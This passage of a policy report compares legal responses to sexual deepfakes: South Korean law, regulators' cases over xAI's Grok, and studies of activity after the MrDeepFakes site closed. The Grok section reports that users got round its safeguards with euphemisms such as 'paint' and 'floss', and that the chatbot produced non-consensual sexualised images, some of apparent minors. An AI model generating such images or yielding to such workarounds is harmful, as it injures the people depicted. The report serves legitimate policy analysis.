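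Courts were lenient under the old law. Of 87 people sentenced or acquitted between June 2020 and June 2024, 34 received suspended prison sentences, 24 went to prison and 14 were fined. Cho Hye-min's 2025 study of 152 judgments found that 47% of offenders received suspended sentences and 43% went to prison. Comparable figures for the amended law do not appear to be available, so it is unclear whether its higher maximum penalty has led to longer sentences.

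### What the rise can show

The amendments cannot explain the jump in 2024, because police had already received 964 reports by the ninth day after the new law took effect. Policing and publicity explain part of it. Reports averaged 1.85 a day before a police crackdown began on 28 August and 6.98 a day after, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. But 1.85 a day was already almost four times the rate for 2023. Either offending had increased before the crackdown, or the Seoul National University case, which became public in May, had made victims more willing to report.

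Other counts have similar weaknesses. The communications regulator's requests for the removal of sexual deepfakes rose from 7,187 in 2023 to 23,107 in 2024, but it was also searching harder. The national victim-support centre handled 423 cases of synthetic or edited images in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024, when public attention to the problem was high. Teenage suspects in a broader group of digital sex crimes increased only from 1,224 to 1,372 between those years, according to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025). Because that rise is much smaller than the rise for deepfakes alone, some of the growth in deepfake suspects may reflect a change in what teenagers did, or in what police looked for, rather than a large number of new offenders.

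The wider law contributed to the later figures because police could now pursue people who only saved or watched fakes. These cases may also raise the proportion solved, since officers often find saved files on a phone they have already seized and so know the suspect from the start. But the rise from 48% to 80% is probably too large for this effect alone to explain, and it is the best evidence that police work improved.

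The trend in 2026 is less clear. Police identified 419 deepfake suspects from January to July, about half the previous year's monthly rate, according to ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, an automated summary of a newspaper report. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reported that more than 17,000 videos had come up for review by the regulator by August, more than in all of 2025. If both figures are right, police caught fewer people while the amount of material grew, which would be hard to explain if enforcement were a strong deterrent.

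### Laws that still overlap

The most serious overlap is with the law protecting children, which sets a minimum of five years in prison for making child sexual exploitation material. Someone convicted under Article 14-2 faces at most seven years and may receive only a fine. In August 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) considered pictures that combined a real child's face with an unknown woman's naked body. It held that no child "appears" in such pictures, because they are the maker's creation. The stricter law can still apply if a picture shows sexual acts and its subject is clearly recognisable as a child, judged by the figure's looks and physical development, the real person's age, and the picture's source and setting. The pictures in this case did not meet this test, so the defendant was guilty only under Article 14-2. New Zealand's Classification Act could well produce the opposite result,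 because a sexualised nude of a child is enough under that Act.

The Information Network Act, which regulates online services, forbids distributing obscene material whether or not anyone in it consented. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, so prosecutors have little reason to prefer this offence to Article 14-2. The ban mainly serves as grounds for the communications regulator to ask services to remove material and Korean internet providers to block foreign sites.

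Police and victim-support centres also seek removals. During the crackdown that ended in October 2025, police sent the regulator 36,135 requests to delete or block illegal videos of all kinds. The National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response searches for copies and asks sites to delete them, as The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026) describes. The center helped 1,807 deepfake victims in 2024, 97% of them female and 92% under 30. Four regions run their own centres with similar services. Victims can get help without knowing which law the offender broke. Baek and Park want the regional removal systems linked to the national one, because otherwise two teams may search for the same image.

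The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds labelling duties for companies that offer generative AI, much as the EU's AI Act does. It does not apply to private individuals who use those companies' services, and a label is not a defence under Article 14-2.

Baek and Park also identify conduct that the broad offence misses. Some offenders post an ordinary photograph of a woman beside a stranger's sex video to suggest that she is the person in it. Article 14-2 does not apply because neither item has been edited, although the harm can be as great as that of a deepfake. The article may also exclude a picture of a real person that a model generates without using an existing recording, a gap that New South Wales closed in 2025. The article does not mention supplying a tool either. The operator of a Telegram bot that produces fakes on request could perhaps be convicted as their maker, but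 that argument is weaker against a developer who only publishes software.

### Getting data out of Telegram

Many of the groups used Telegram, a messaging service based abroad that had long ignored Korean investigators. After the 2024 revelations, police opened a preliminary inquiry into whether the company had aided the crimes, and the regulator set up a direct line to the company for removal requests. French prosecutors charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. A month later the company announced that it would give authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. In January 2025 Seoul police said they had broken up a blackmail ring on Telegram and that the company had given data to a Korean investigation for the first time. The French charges, which threatened Durov personally, may well have influenced the company more than anything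 the Korean police did.

Police can also investigate without the company's help. Since June 2025, they have been able to go undercover when the victims are adults, a power previously limited to crimes against children. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports a case that began with an undercover inquiry into a Telegram chat room. The suspect is a Seoul police officer accused of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew. Investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession, so the possession offence could apply even to those he had not made.

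Cooperation from foreign companies remains patchy. According to Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, foreign messaging services and platforms answered about 58% of 26,697 police data requests. The figure does not show how often Telegram complied. Kim Byung-joon of the communications regulator said that overseas sites rarely remove material on request and that there is no practical way to compel them. Cho Seung-no, a Seoul cybercrime officer, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that helps police obtain evidence from other member countries. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023.

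### Viewers, teenagers and voters

The offence of viewing is the most contested part of the 2024 reform. Jeong Kyeong-hwan, a legal scholar cited by Baek and Park, argues that the amended law creates a conflict between protecting victims and freedom of expression without defining its terms precisely enough. He wants clearer rules on what counts as synthesis, how identifiable the victim must be and what each participant must have intended. Article 14-2 also has no reasonable excuse defence like the one in the British creation offence, so a victim's friend who saved a copy as evidence would have to rely on general principles of criminal law.

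Supporters reasonably reply that possessing or viewing genuine intimate footage filmed or shared without consent has been a crime since 2020, and that exempting fakes would have treated victims of fakes as less important. They also point out that the Supreme Court requires a possessor to know what the file is, which should protect people who come across one by accident. Proving what a viewer knew may be difficult when nothing on the page identifies the person shown, but much easier in a chat group devoted to members' classmates.

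The second criticism is that a longer maximum sentence means little to most suspects because of their age. By late 2024, 94 of that year's 573 suspects were between 10 and 13, too young for criminal punishment. Older teenagers often go through the juvenile system, and the Supreme Court's *디지털 성범죄 양형기준* (2021), its sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes, cover only adult defendants. Cho, the cybercrime officer, says many suspects treated the fakes as entertainment and did not realise how serious the offence was.

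The Ministry of Education's survey of 2,145 pupils in November 2024 complicates that explanation, because 89% already regarded such fakes as a crime that deserved punishment. Asked why others made them, 55% chose "as a prank" and 44% thought offenders did not expect to be caught. Baek and Park conclude that pupils need more than knowledge of the law, and want lessons to teach bystanders how to help a victim. Schools can also act faster than courts. In a case reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026), a school ordered a pupil to transfer after he was accused of making fakes of three classmates.

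Kim notes that police must in principle notify a minor's parents about an investigation, and that some teenage victims decide not to report for that reason.

Election law is stricter. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may make or post a deepfake for campaigning if it is hard to distinguish from reality. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, according to *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*, a report in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. Before the presidential election of June 2025, the election commission warned voters that the ban covered fakes supporting a candidate as well as those attacking one. A ban on flattering fakes is difficult to justify as protection for the person depicted, and a judge like the one who struck down California's election laws would almost certainly reject it. Its defenders can answer that it protects voters,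 lasts only three months and leaves obvious caricature alone. That last safeguard depends on officials applying the definition carefully, yet the commission illustrated its warning with the popular profile pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, which nobody would mistake for photographs.

### The standard case in South Korea

| Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making the picture | Offence, up to seven years |
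| Keeping it | Offence, up to three years |
| Showing it to a friend | Uncertain for B; the friend may commit an offence by looking |
| Posting it | Offence, up to seven years |
| Supplying the web tool | No specific offence |
| Hosting the forum | Removal request, then blocking within South Korea |

B's motive makes no difference, because a prosecutor has to prove only that B acted deliberately and against A's will. A nude image very likely qualifies, since the Supreme Court raised no objection to treating the bare-breasted composite as a fake under the Act. B could be convicted even if no one else had seen the picture, whereas in most other places covered so far B would not yet have committed an offence.

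The Act punishes "providing" a fake or displaying it openly, and B may be doing neither by showing it to a friend on a phone in private. Viewing is also an offence, so a friend who knew what the picture was and chose to look at it could be liable even if B was not liable for showing it.

A can report B to the police and, without waiting for a conviction, ask the national centre to search for copies. The regulator can ask the forum to delete the picture, and if the operator ignores the request, Korean internet providers can block the site. Users outside South Korea could still open the page and copy the picture to sites the regulator has not yet found.

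## Grok in early 2026: one incident before many regulators

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Many of the results appeared in public replies. X is available in most countries, so authorities enforcing online-safety, data-protection, consumer and criminal law all had grounds to act on the same facts. By early December 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner had found that the companies broke the law, but no regulator is known to have fined them over the images.

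### How the feature worked

The fullest official account of the product is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The report describes three ways to use Grok. X Corp. provides a chatbot inside X, while xAI runs a separate app and website as well as the @Grok account, which replies when users mention it in a conversation on X. Images from the chatbot or the separate app stay private unless the user shares a link, but images that @Grok makes in a public conversation are public from the start.

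xAI built up these functions gradually. Grok could generate images from August 2024. The @Grok account gained the same ability in March 2025, and about a month later it could also edit photographs. A new model introduced in July 2025 was better at preserving the face in the original picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by other people. The button took users to the separate Grok website, where they could alter a picture, and they could then post the result on X.

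The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" then got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". They said they learned of the problem on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The apology alone would be weak evidence of what the companies knew, since it came from a chatbot.

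### How many images

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's image feature had produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted the sexualised images in the sample and scaled up to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children. The sample is large enough for a reliable total, but the figure for children is based on only about 100 pictures, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

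AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That 2% is about four times the share of children in CCDH's sample, but the figures are not directly comparable because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and apparently counted images whether or not they were sexualised. Press reports put the number of sexualised images at 1.8 million over roughly the same days that CCDH studied.

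These figures are not counts of crimes. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, which the categories "sexualised" and "minimal clothing" include but many statutes do not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, covers nudity and sexual conduct. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves. However, the estimates may miss some images because they mostly describe those made through X. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count non-consensual images made with its separate app.

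### What the companies changed

X and xAI said they began searching for abusive images on 28 December, but did not introduce their main technical restrictions until more than ten days later. On 8 January they limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers, and xAI stopped the account from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January xAI extended that block to the chatbot inside X and the separate app, for both paying and non-paying users.

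Limiting the function to subscribers drew the most criticism, because it appeared to turn a harmful function into a paid feature. It probably still reduced the number of images, since most users do not pay and those who do are easier to trace. The block on prompts addressed the problem more directly, but it did not apply to the separate app for another six days.

xAI also began to block some requests by location. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, it said in January that it stopped users from generating sexualised images of real people in places where this was illegal. Under such a policy, a gap in national law can become a gap in the product's safeguards. In England, for example, making a synthetic intimate image was not yet an offence in mid-January. The company must also decide what each country's law forbids, and users can disguise their location.

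The restrictions had some effect. On 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images it sampled, down from over half. In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was unimpressed because X had not given the baseline figure, and xAI gave no figures for the separate app.

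Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that Wired had found Grok's website still hosting dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official, and that people were openly publishing guides to evading the restrictions. By then xAI had introduced more safeguards, including blocking non-paying users from generating images in the separate app's main image tool.

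### The proceedings

The table lists the main proceedings concerning the images. Dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

| Authority or claimant | Law | Main question | Opened | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Information Technology Act and its rules for online services | Had X taken enough care to keep its hosting exemption? | 2 January, by notice | X removed posts and accounts; no penalty known |
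| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules on online services and prohibited content | Should people in the country have access to Grok? | 10 January, by block | Access restored on conditions |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law | The same | 11 January, by block | Access restored in January |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act 2021 | Did the images break the rules on intimate images or child abuse material? | January | No penalty known |
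| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content? | 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope since October |
| California's attorney general | State consumer and deepfake law | Did xAI help people make and spread the images? | 14 January | Open in April; no outcome known |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | PIPEDA | Did the companies have consent and an appropriate purpose? | 15 January | Breach found on 11 June; under monitoring |
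| Brazil's data-protection authority, consumer agency and federal prosecutors | Data-protection and consumer law | Had the companies done enough to prevent misuse? | January | Open in April; no outcome known |
| Ashley St. Clair and other private claimants, United States | Civil law | Is xAI liable for what its own model makes? | From January | No judgment known |
| European Commission | DSA | Did X assess the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform? | 26 January | Open |
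| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), United Kingdom | UK data-protection law | Was the use of personal data lawful and the design safe? | 3 February | No finding published |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Much the same as the ICO's | February | No decision known |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Were X's managers complicit in spreading child abuse material? | Existing case from 2025, later widened | Open |
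| Oregon and Virginia attorneys general | Consumer protection law | Did the companies mislead people about safety? | 23 November | Two new lawsuits |

The French case is the only one in which individuals could face prison. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, who controls both companies, for questioning in April, but he did not attend. According to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026), prosecutors were also investigating alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

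Section 230 covers what users post, but xAI's own model produced these pictures, so the private claims in the United States raise a question that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the law. St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, claims that Grok made explicit images of her without her consent and that xAI chose to "willfully turn a blind eye", according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026). The company can answer that the user chose the photograph and wrote the prompt. Vergnolle also cites an amended complaint against xAI alleging that it failed to install "industry-standard guardrails", and accusations that it trained Grok on child abuse material, though neither allegation is a finding.

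The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits try to avoid this difficulty by relying on what the companies said about their products. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026), the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent non-consensual sexualised images, and advertised the lack of safeguards as "spicy mode". Section 230 is much less likely to bar a claim about a company's own advertising than one about users' posts.

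### Which law produced a change first

No authority had issued a ruling when the companies introduced the restrictions of 8 and 14 January. The earliest formal demand came from India on 2 January, when the IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done and warned that X could lose its hosting exemption. According to Indian press reports, X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. This is the clearest link between a specific law and a specific result, though the result was the removal of material, not a change to the product's design.

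The restrictions of 8 January came before the investigations in Britain, California, Canada and the EU, but regulators had already been in touch informally. The ICO, for instance, said on 7 January that it had urgently asked both companies for information. The extension of 14 January came just after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and two days after Ofcom opened its case. Any of these actions could have prompted it, as could newspaper coverage or American lawmakers' demands that Apple and Google remove the apps.

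There is better evidence that losing access to a market mattered to the company. SpaceX became the parent company of X and xAI in February. In April, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the inquiries could lead to a loss of access to markets and acknowledged that this had happened before. The blocks took effect at once and required no proof that the company had broken a particular duty. They also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless, which officials in a country with stronger protection for expression might struggle to justify.

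### The Canadian finding

Canada's commissioner published his findings on 11 June, less than five months after opening the complaints. X Corp. and xAI argued that the user who writes a prompt, not the company, collects and uses the information in the photograph, and does so for personal or artistic purposes. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to users as a business. A customer's personal use does not make the company's own activity personal, so the household exemptions that may protect someone like B under other privacy laws would not protect the supplier.

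He also held that a deepfake is personal information even though what it shows is false, because it appears to be about an identifiable person. The companies needed express consent because the pictures were sensitive, the potential harm was serious, and nobody who posts a holiday photograph expects it to be used this way. They admitted they had no process for obtaining consent from the people shown.

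The commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service, but concluded that this made strong technical safeguards necessary rather than excusing the companies. He also applied a rule that an organisation may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that made non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and they could have offered the lawful functions with better safeguards at a comparable cost.

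The finding had limited force. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, the image model, until they could prove that their safeguards worked, and they refused. They did agree to provide quarterly reports, an annual outside audit and evidence that they were monitoring for evasion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that he cannot issue orders, and he used the case to ask Parliament for the power to do so and to impose financial penalties. That may partly explain the speed of the investigation, since a company has less reason to contest every step when the result is not binding.

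### Why Ofcom narrowed its case

Ofcom began with a wide investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect users from illegal content and to protect children from harmful content. In the update of 14 October to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator announced that it would pursue only the duties about illegal content for the time being. (X Internet Unlimited Company is X's Irish company, which provides the service in Europe.)

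The reason was a separate problem that Ofcom had found during the inquiry. Under certain conditions, account holders who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X meant only for adults. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it at once when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom decided it could finish the case faster by concentrating on illegal content.

Ofcom set aside the duties that protect children as viewers without deciding whether X had broken them, and said it might return to them. X therefore faces no penalty under those duties for now, and other platforms have no ruling on how reliable their age checks must be. Sexual images of children are illegal content, so the case still covers them, along with intimate images of adults.

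Ofcom has also yet to decide the central questions of whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent it and removed it quickly enough. Services had to complete their first risk assessment by 16 March 2025. The @Grok account began generating images that month but could not yet edit them. The Online Safety Act requires a further assessment before a service makes a significant change to its design, so X may have to show what it did before adding the editing function and the button.

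If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before reaching a decision. Ofcom had promised a further update before the end of 2026.

### The risk reports that left out Grok

The DSA requires X to assess its risks every year and to send the European Commission a special assessment before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the lack of such an assessment for Grok among the suspected breaches.

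Vergnolle studied whether the law allowed X to leave Grok out of its annual reports. She examined the legal and technical links between X and the three versions of Grok, and concluded that each is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the annual assessment must cover. X may argue that a different company, xAI, runs the @Grok account. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that in many ways the account "is like any other user account on X". That is hard to accept because the account's output depends on a function built into the platform. The argument that a different company is responsible is even harder to accept for the chatbot, which X Corp. provides itself.

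The Canadian report shows that neither company's privacy assessments fully covered image generation through the @Grok account. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the account, which it considered just another way to use existing functions. The commissioner disagreed because the account published its results to everyone in a conversation. X Corp. assessed the image model introduced in December 2024 but did not update its assessment for the July 2025 model until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

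Vergnolle sees a wider problem if platforms can decide which of their functions to assess. The Commission has examined the quality of assessments in other cases. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Commission called Meta's work on younger children "incomplete and arbitrary", and fined the shopping platform Temu after finding that it had relied on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service. An assessment that omits a function should be easier to fault than one that covers it badly, unless X persuades the Commission that Grok was outside the assessment's scope.

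### Coordination and duplicated work

The British regulators have divided the work most clearly. The ICO (2026) opened its investigations on 3 February, the same day Ofcom explained the limits of its own powers, and said it was working with Ofcom to align their roles. Ofcom is investigating only X, while the ICO is investigating both X and xAI, including the separate app that falls outside Ofcom's powers. The ICO can also examine how xAI designed the model, as well as what happened to the pictures on X.

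In the EU, the European Commission leads the investigation under the DSA, and Ireland's media regulator supports it because X's European company is in Ireland, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the GDPR case.

The clearest duplication is between that Irish inquiry and the ICO's. The United Kingdom kept almost the same data-protection law when it left the EU, so two authorities are now applying nearly identical rules to the same company and the same images. Ofcom and the Commission also overlap, since both are examining how X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal material. None of these regulators has disclosed whether they are sharing evidence or separately asking the companies for the same documents. The Canadian report is public, so any of them can use its dates and the companies'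 statements about consent.

American states have acted together without dividing the work. According to Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), 35 attorneys general from both parties had demanded safeguards before Oregon sued. Oregon and Virginia then filed separate but similar lawsuits on the same day. Two courts may therefore answer the same question differently, although each state controls its own case and can seek remedies for its own residents.

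### Pressure from every side, or delay?

One view is that the number of authorities was an advantage. xAI and X changed the product twice within three weeks of adding the button, too soon for any single regulator to have completed an investigation. The companies also risked fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover from the ICO, 6% from the Commission and 10% from Ofcom. In August, SpaceX said it had set aside more than US$350 million for probable litigation costs. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists Grok's sexualised images among the causes. The sum also covers privacy and patent disputes, so the share attributable to the images is unknown.

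The other view is that each authority could leave the hardest work to the others. Michael Ting's model of duplicated agencies predicts this when the agencies want much the same thing, as these apparently did. The results so far seem to fit the model. Eleven months after the images appeared, the authorities have produced one finding, without a penalty. A British case has become narrower, and the Commission has not published preliminary findings in its case.

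But slow cases are common where only one regulator is involved. On 3 December the Commission announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, in a case it opened in April 2024. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026), the Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X for breaching transparency rules, came in December 2025, two years after it opened its first case against the company. Vergnolle also points to US government pressure to enforce the DSA less strictly. Those causes would slow the Grok case even if no other country had taken an interest. No regulator has said that it held back because another was acting.

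The evidence therefore supports the first view for January but does not establish the second for the following months. The number of authorities probably put more pressure on the companies to act, but it did not help any one authority prove a breach faster. The people in the pictures benefited least. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing intimate images or child abuse material after reports from users in Canada, where about 8.8 million people used the platform each day. Regulators' requests for better safeguards could prevent new images, but someone whose picture was already online still had to find and report it.

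## The closure of MrDeepFakes: where users and content went

Regulators could question X and xAI because both have offices, lawyers and shareholders. But MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025, had an anonymous operator. It paid its video makers in cryptocurrency, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*. The site closed a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so its closure is the nearest thing to a test of whether offenders and hosts move to escape the law.

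In February 2018 Reddit, under public pressure, banned a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepFakes opened within about a week, and many of the community's members moved there. It grew into a video library with a forum where people commissioned fakes and got technical help. Ding and colleagues put its membership at more than 650,000 by the time it closed.

### Why the site closed

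On 5 May 2025 a notice on the MrDeepFakes home page announced that "a critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that data loss made it impossible to continue, and that the site would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* noted that the videos and forums were already gone when reporters looked.

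Two days later CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) identified a hospital pharmacist living near Toronto as a key person behind the site. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative group that had worked with CBC and two Danish news organisations, noted that the site closed soon after reporters approached him for comment, and thought the two events were connected. Bellingcat has an interest in that explanation, but the timing is as consistent with it as with a link to the vote in Congress. Nobody appears to have named the service provider, so it is unknown whether the provider feared the new law, the publicity or something else.

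The operator was in Canada, which has a working police force. Victims there lacked legal protection, according to the OECD's *Mastermind of Major Deepfake Porn Site Exposed in Canada* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. But he also kept his name secret for years, so it is unclear from his case alone whether weak law or secrecy protected him.

### How two researchers measured the aftermath

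Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University studied what happened next and published their results in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote of 28 April. The sites were 4chan and two that they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

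Their method, synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the events under study. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted mixture of the same site's ordinary pornography sections that closely followed the deepfake section before 28 April. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the events had targeted it. If the deepfake section shows the largest change, chance is a less likely explanation.

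| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank among sections compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, one section for requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
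| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The largest increase in the table is the least certain of those that ranked first, because it ranked first of ten rather than first of 51. To check what people were requesting on 4chan, the researchers read 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for synthetic intimate images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

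### How much the law explains

The study cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the closure because the two came a week apart. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explicitly treat them as one combined event.

The study also tests only the response to the law's enactment, because data collection ended before the removal duty began and before the first conviction. It found no sign that any of the three sites was removing material. Users may react differently now that there have been prison sentences and domain seizures, so repeating the study with 2026 data would be useful.

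On Website A the gap began to open in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the Act, or they may have been reacting to the 16 March deadline for risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act. Moving the starting date back to 16 March barely changed the average gap in posts, which rose from 737 to 763 a week. This makes the growth more credible, but its cause is less certain. The comparison for 4chan starts in the middle of a disruption, because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April and its traffic did not recover until about 19 May.

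Better software could also explain the growth, and the method does not handle this possibility well. Image generators improved and spread during 2025, which would increase posting in deepfake sections but have little effect on the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. Website B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, so some of the growth there may come from users starting to use it, and the label also covers invented people. The two Website B categories more likely to show real people did not grow significantly.

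Website A also appears to have gained too many contributors for migration from MrDeepFakes to be the only cause. It gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or roughly 2,500 over the 23 weeks, whereas an earlier study had counted only 1,880 people who ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. The comparison is rough, because people count as newly active after two months' absence, so the same person can be counted twice, and because people who only watched videos on MrDeepFakes may have started posting elsewhere.

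Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity around without suppressing it. The evidence that activity wasn't suppressed is good, at least for these three sites, but the evidence that it moved is indirect, since nobody tracked individual users from MrDeepFakes to other sites. No one appears to have measured how much of the MrDeepFakes video library survives elsewhere, which matters more to the women shown in it than where the forum members went.

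The researchers draw a parallel with American law on sex advertising. Two large advertising sites stopped operating within weeks of Congress passing two anti-trafficking bills in 2018. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that within months, advertisements and visitors had increased significantly on sites outside American jurisdiction. This is better evidence that activity moves beyond the reach of a particular country's law, but these users were buying and selling a service, so they had more reason to follow the market than people who post fakes without pay.

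### Teachers, requests and private groups

*It Takes a Forum* shows how people move within online deepfake communities. Researchers from the University of Florida and Georgetown University analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. They read only text. The tools people shared on 4chan were mostly models and software for making images on their own computers. On Reddit, about 5% of the posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudification service, and two-thirds of those included a referral link, which could earn the poster free credits.

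When one service tightened its rules, some people moved to another. Mentions on 4chan of image-making resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people that spring. The researchers call this possible displacement, but the two-month delay leaves room for other causes. Users also shared files through storage services and private messaging groups. On Reddit, mentions of the most promoted service fell sharply after October, when the company gave itself the right to cancel users' rewards. Some customers went to competitors, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depended on the rewards.

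The people who teach others to make deepfakes, whom the researchers call "educators", may matter more than any site. They wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan comments, but they answered questions, kept collections of guides and helped beginners whose attempts had failed. People had reason to seek their help, because asking someone else for an image rarely worked. Only 62 of 17,702 requests received one. Of the 71 users who posted under a name and began making images during the study, 40 (56.3%) had dealt with an educator beforehand.

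That figure does not show that the teaching caused the change, since people who have already decided to make images are the most likely to ask for lessons. It also comes from the small minority who used names. But if teaching has even part of its apparent effect, closing a website leaves behind people who can make images without it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover teaching. The English offence of supplying a generator covers information in electronic form, but a written guide probably would not count as a generator.

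Forum users also discussed the law, and often misunderstood it. In August 2025, one user claimed that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in the United Kingdom. Making it was still legal, but sharing it had been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. In October, another user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law, and was told that nobody had been and that such pictures still appeared every day.

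Some users changed how they shared material because of the law. Long-standing members, who wrote 8% of the comments, made a third of the references to one encrypted messaging service. One said that the American statute did not technically cover sharing in private groups. According to another user, a prolific maker of models avoided the usual websites because he was American. Both men were forum shopping between channels rather than jurisdictions, looking for a gap in the law that already applied to them. That gap may not exist, since Congress did not define "publish" and no court has decided whether posting to a private group counts as publishing.

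### What one country can reach

Ding and colleagues group their 11 categories of technology into five roles. They do not sort the categories by country, but a reader can roughly judge how far one government's power extends over each.

| Role | Technologies | Reach of a single country |
|---|---|---|
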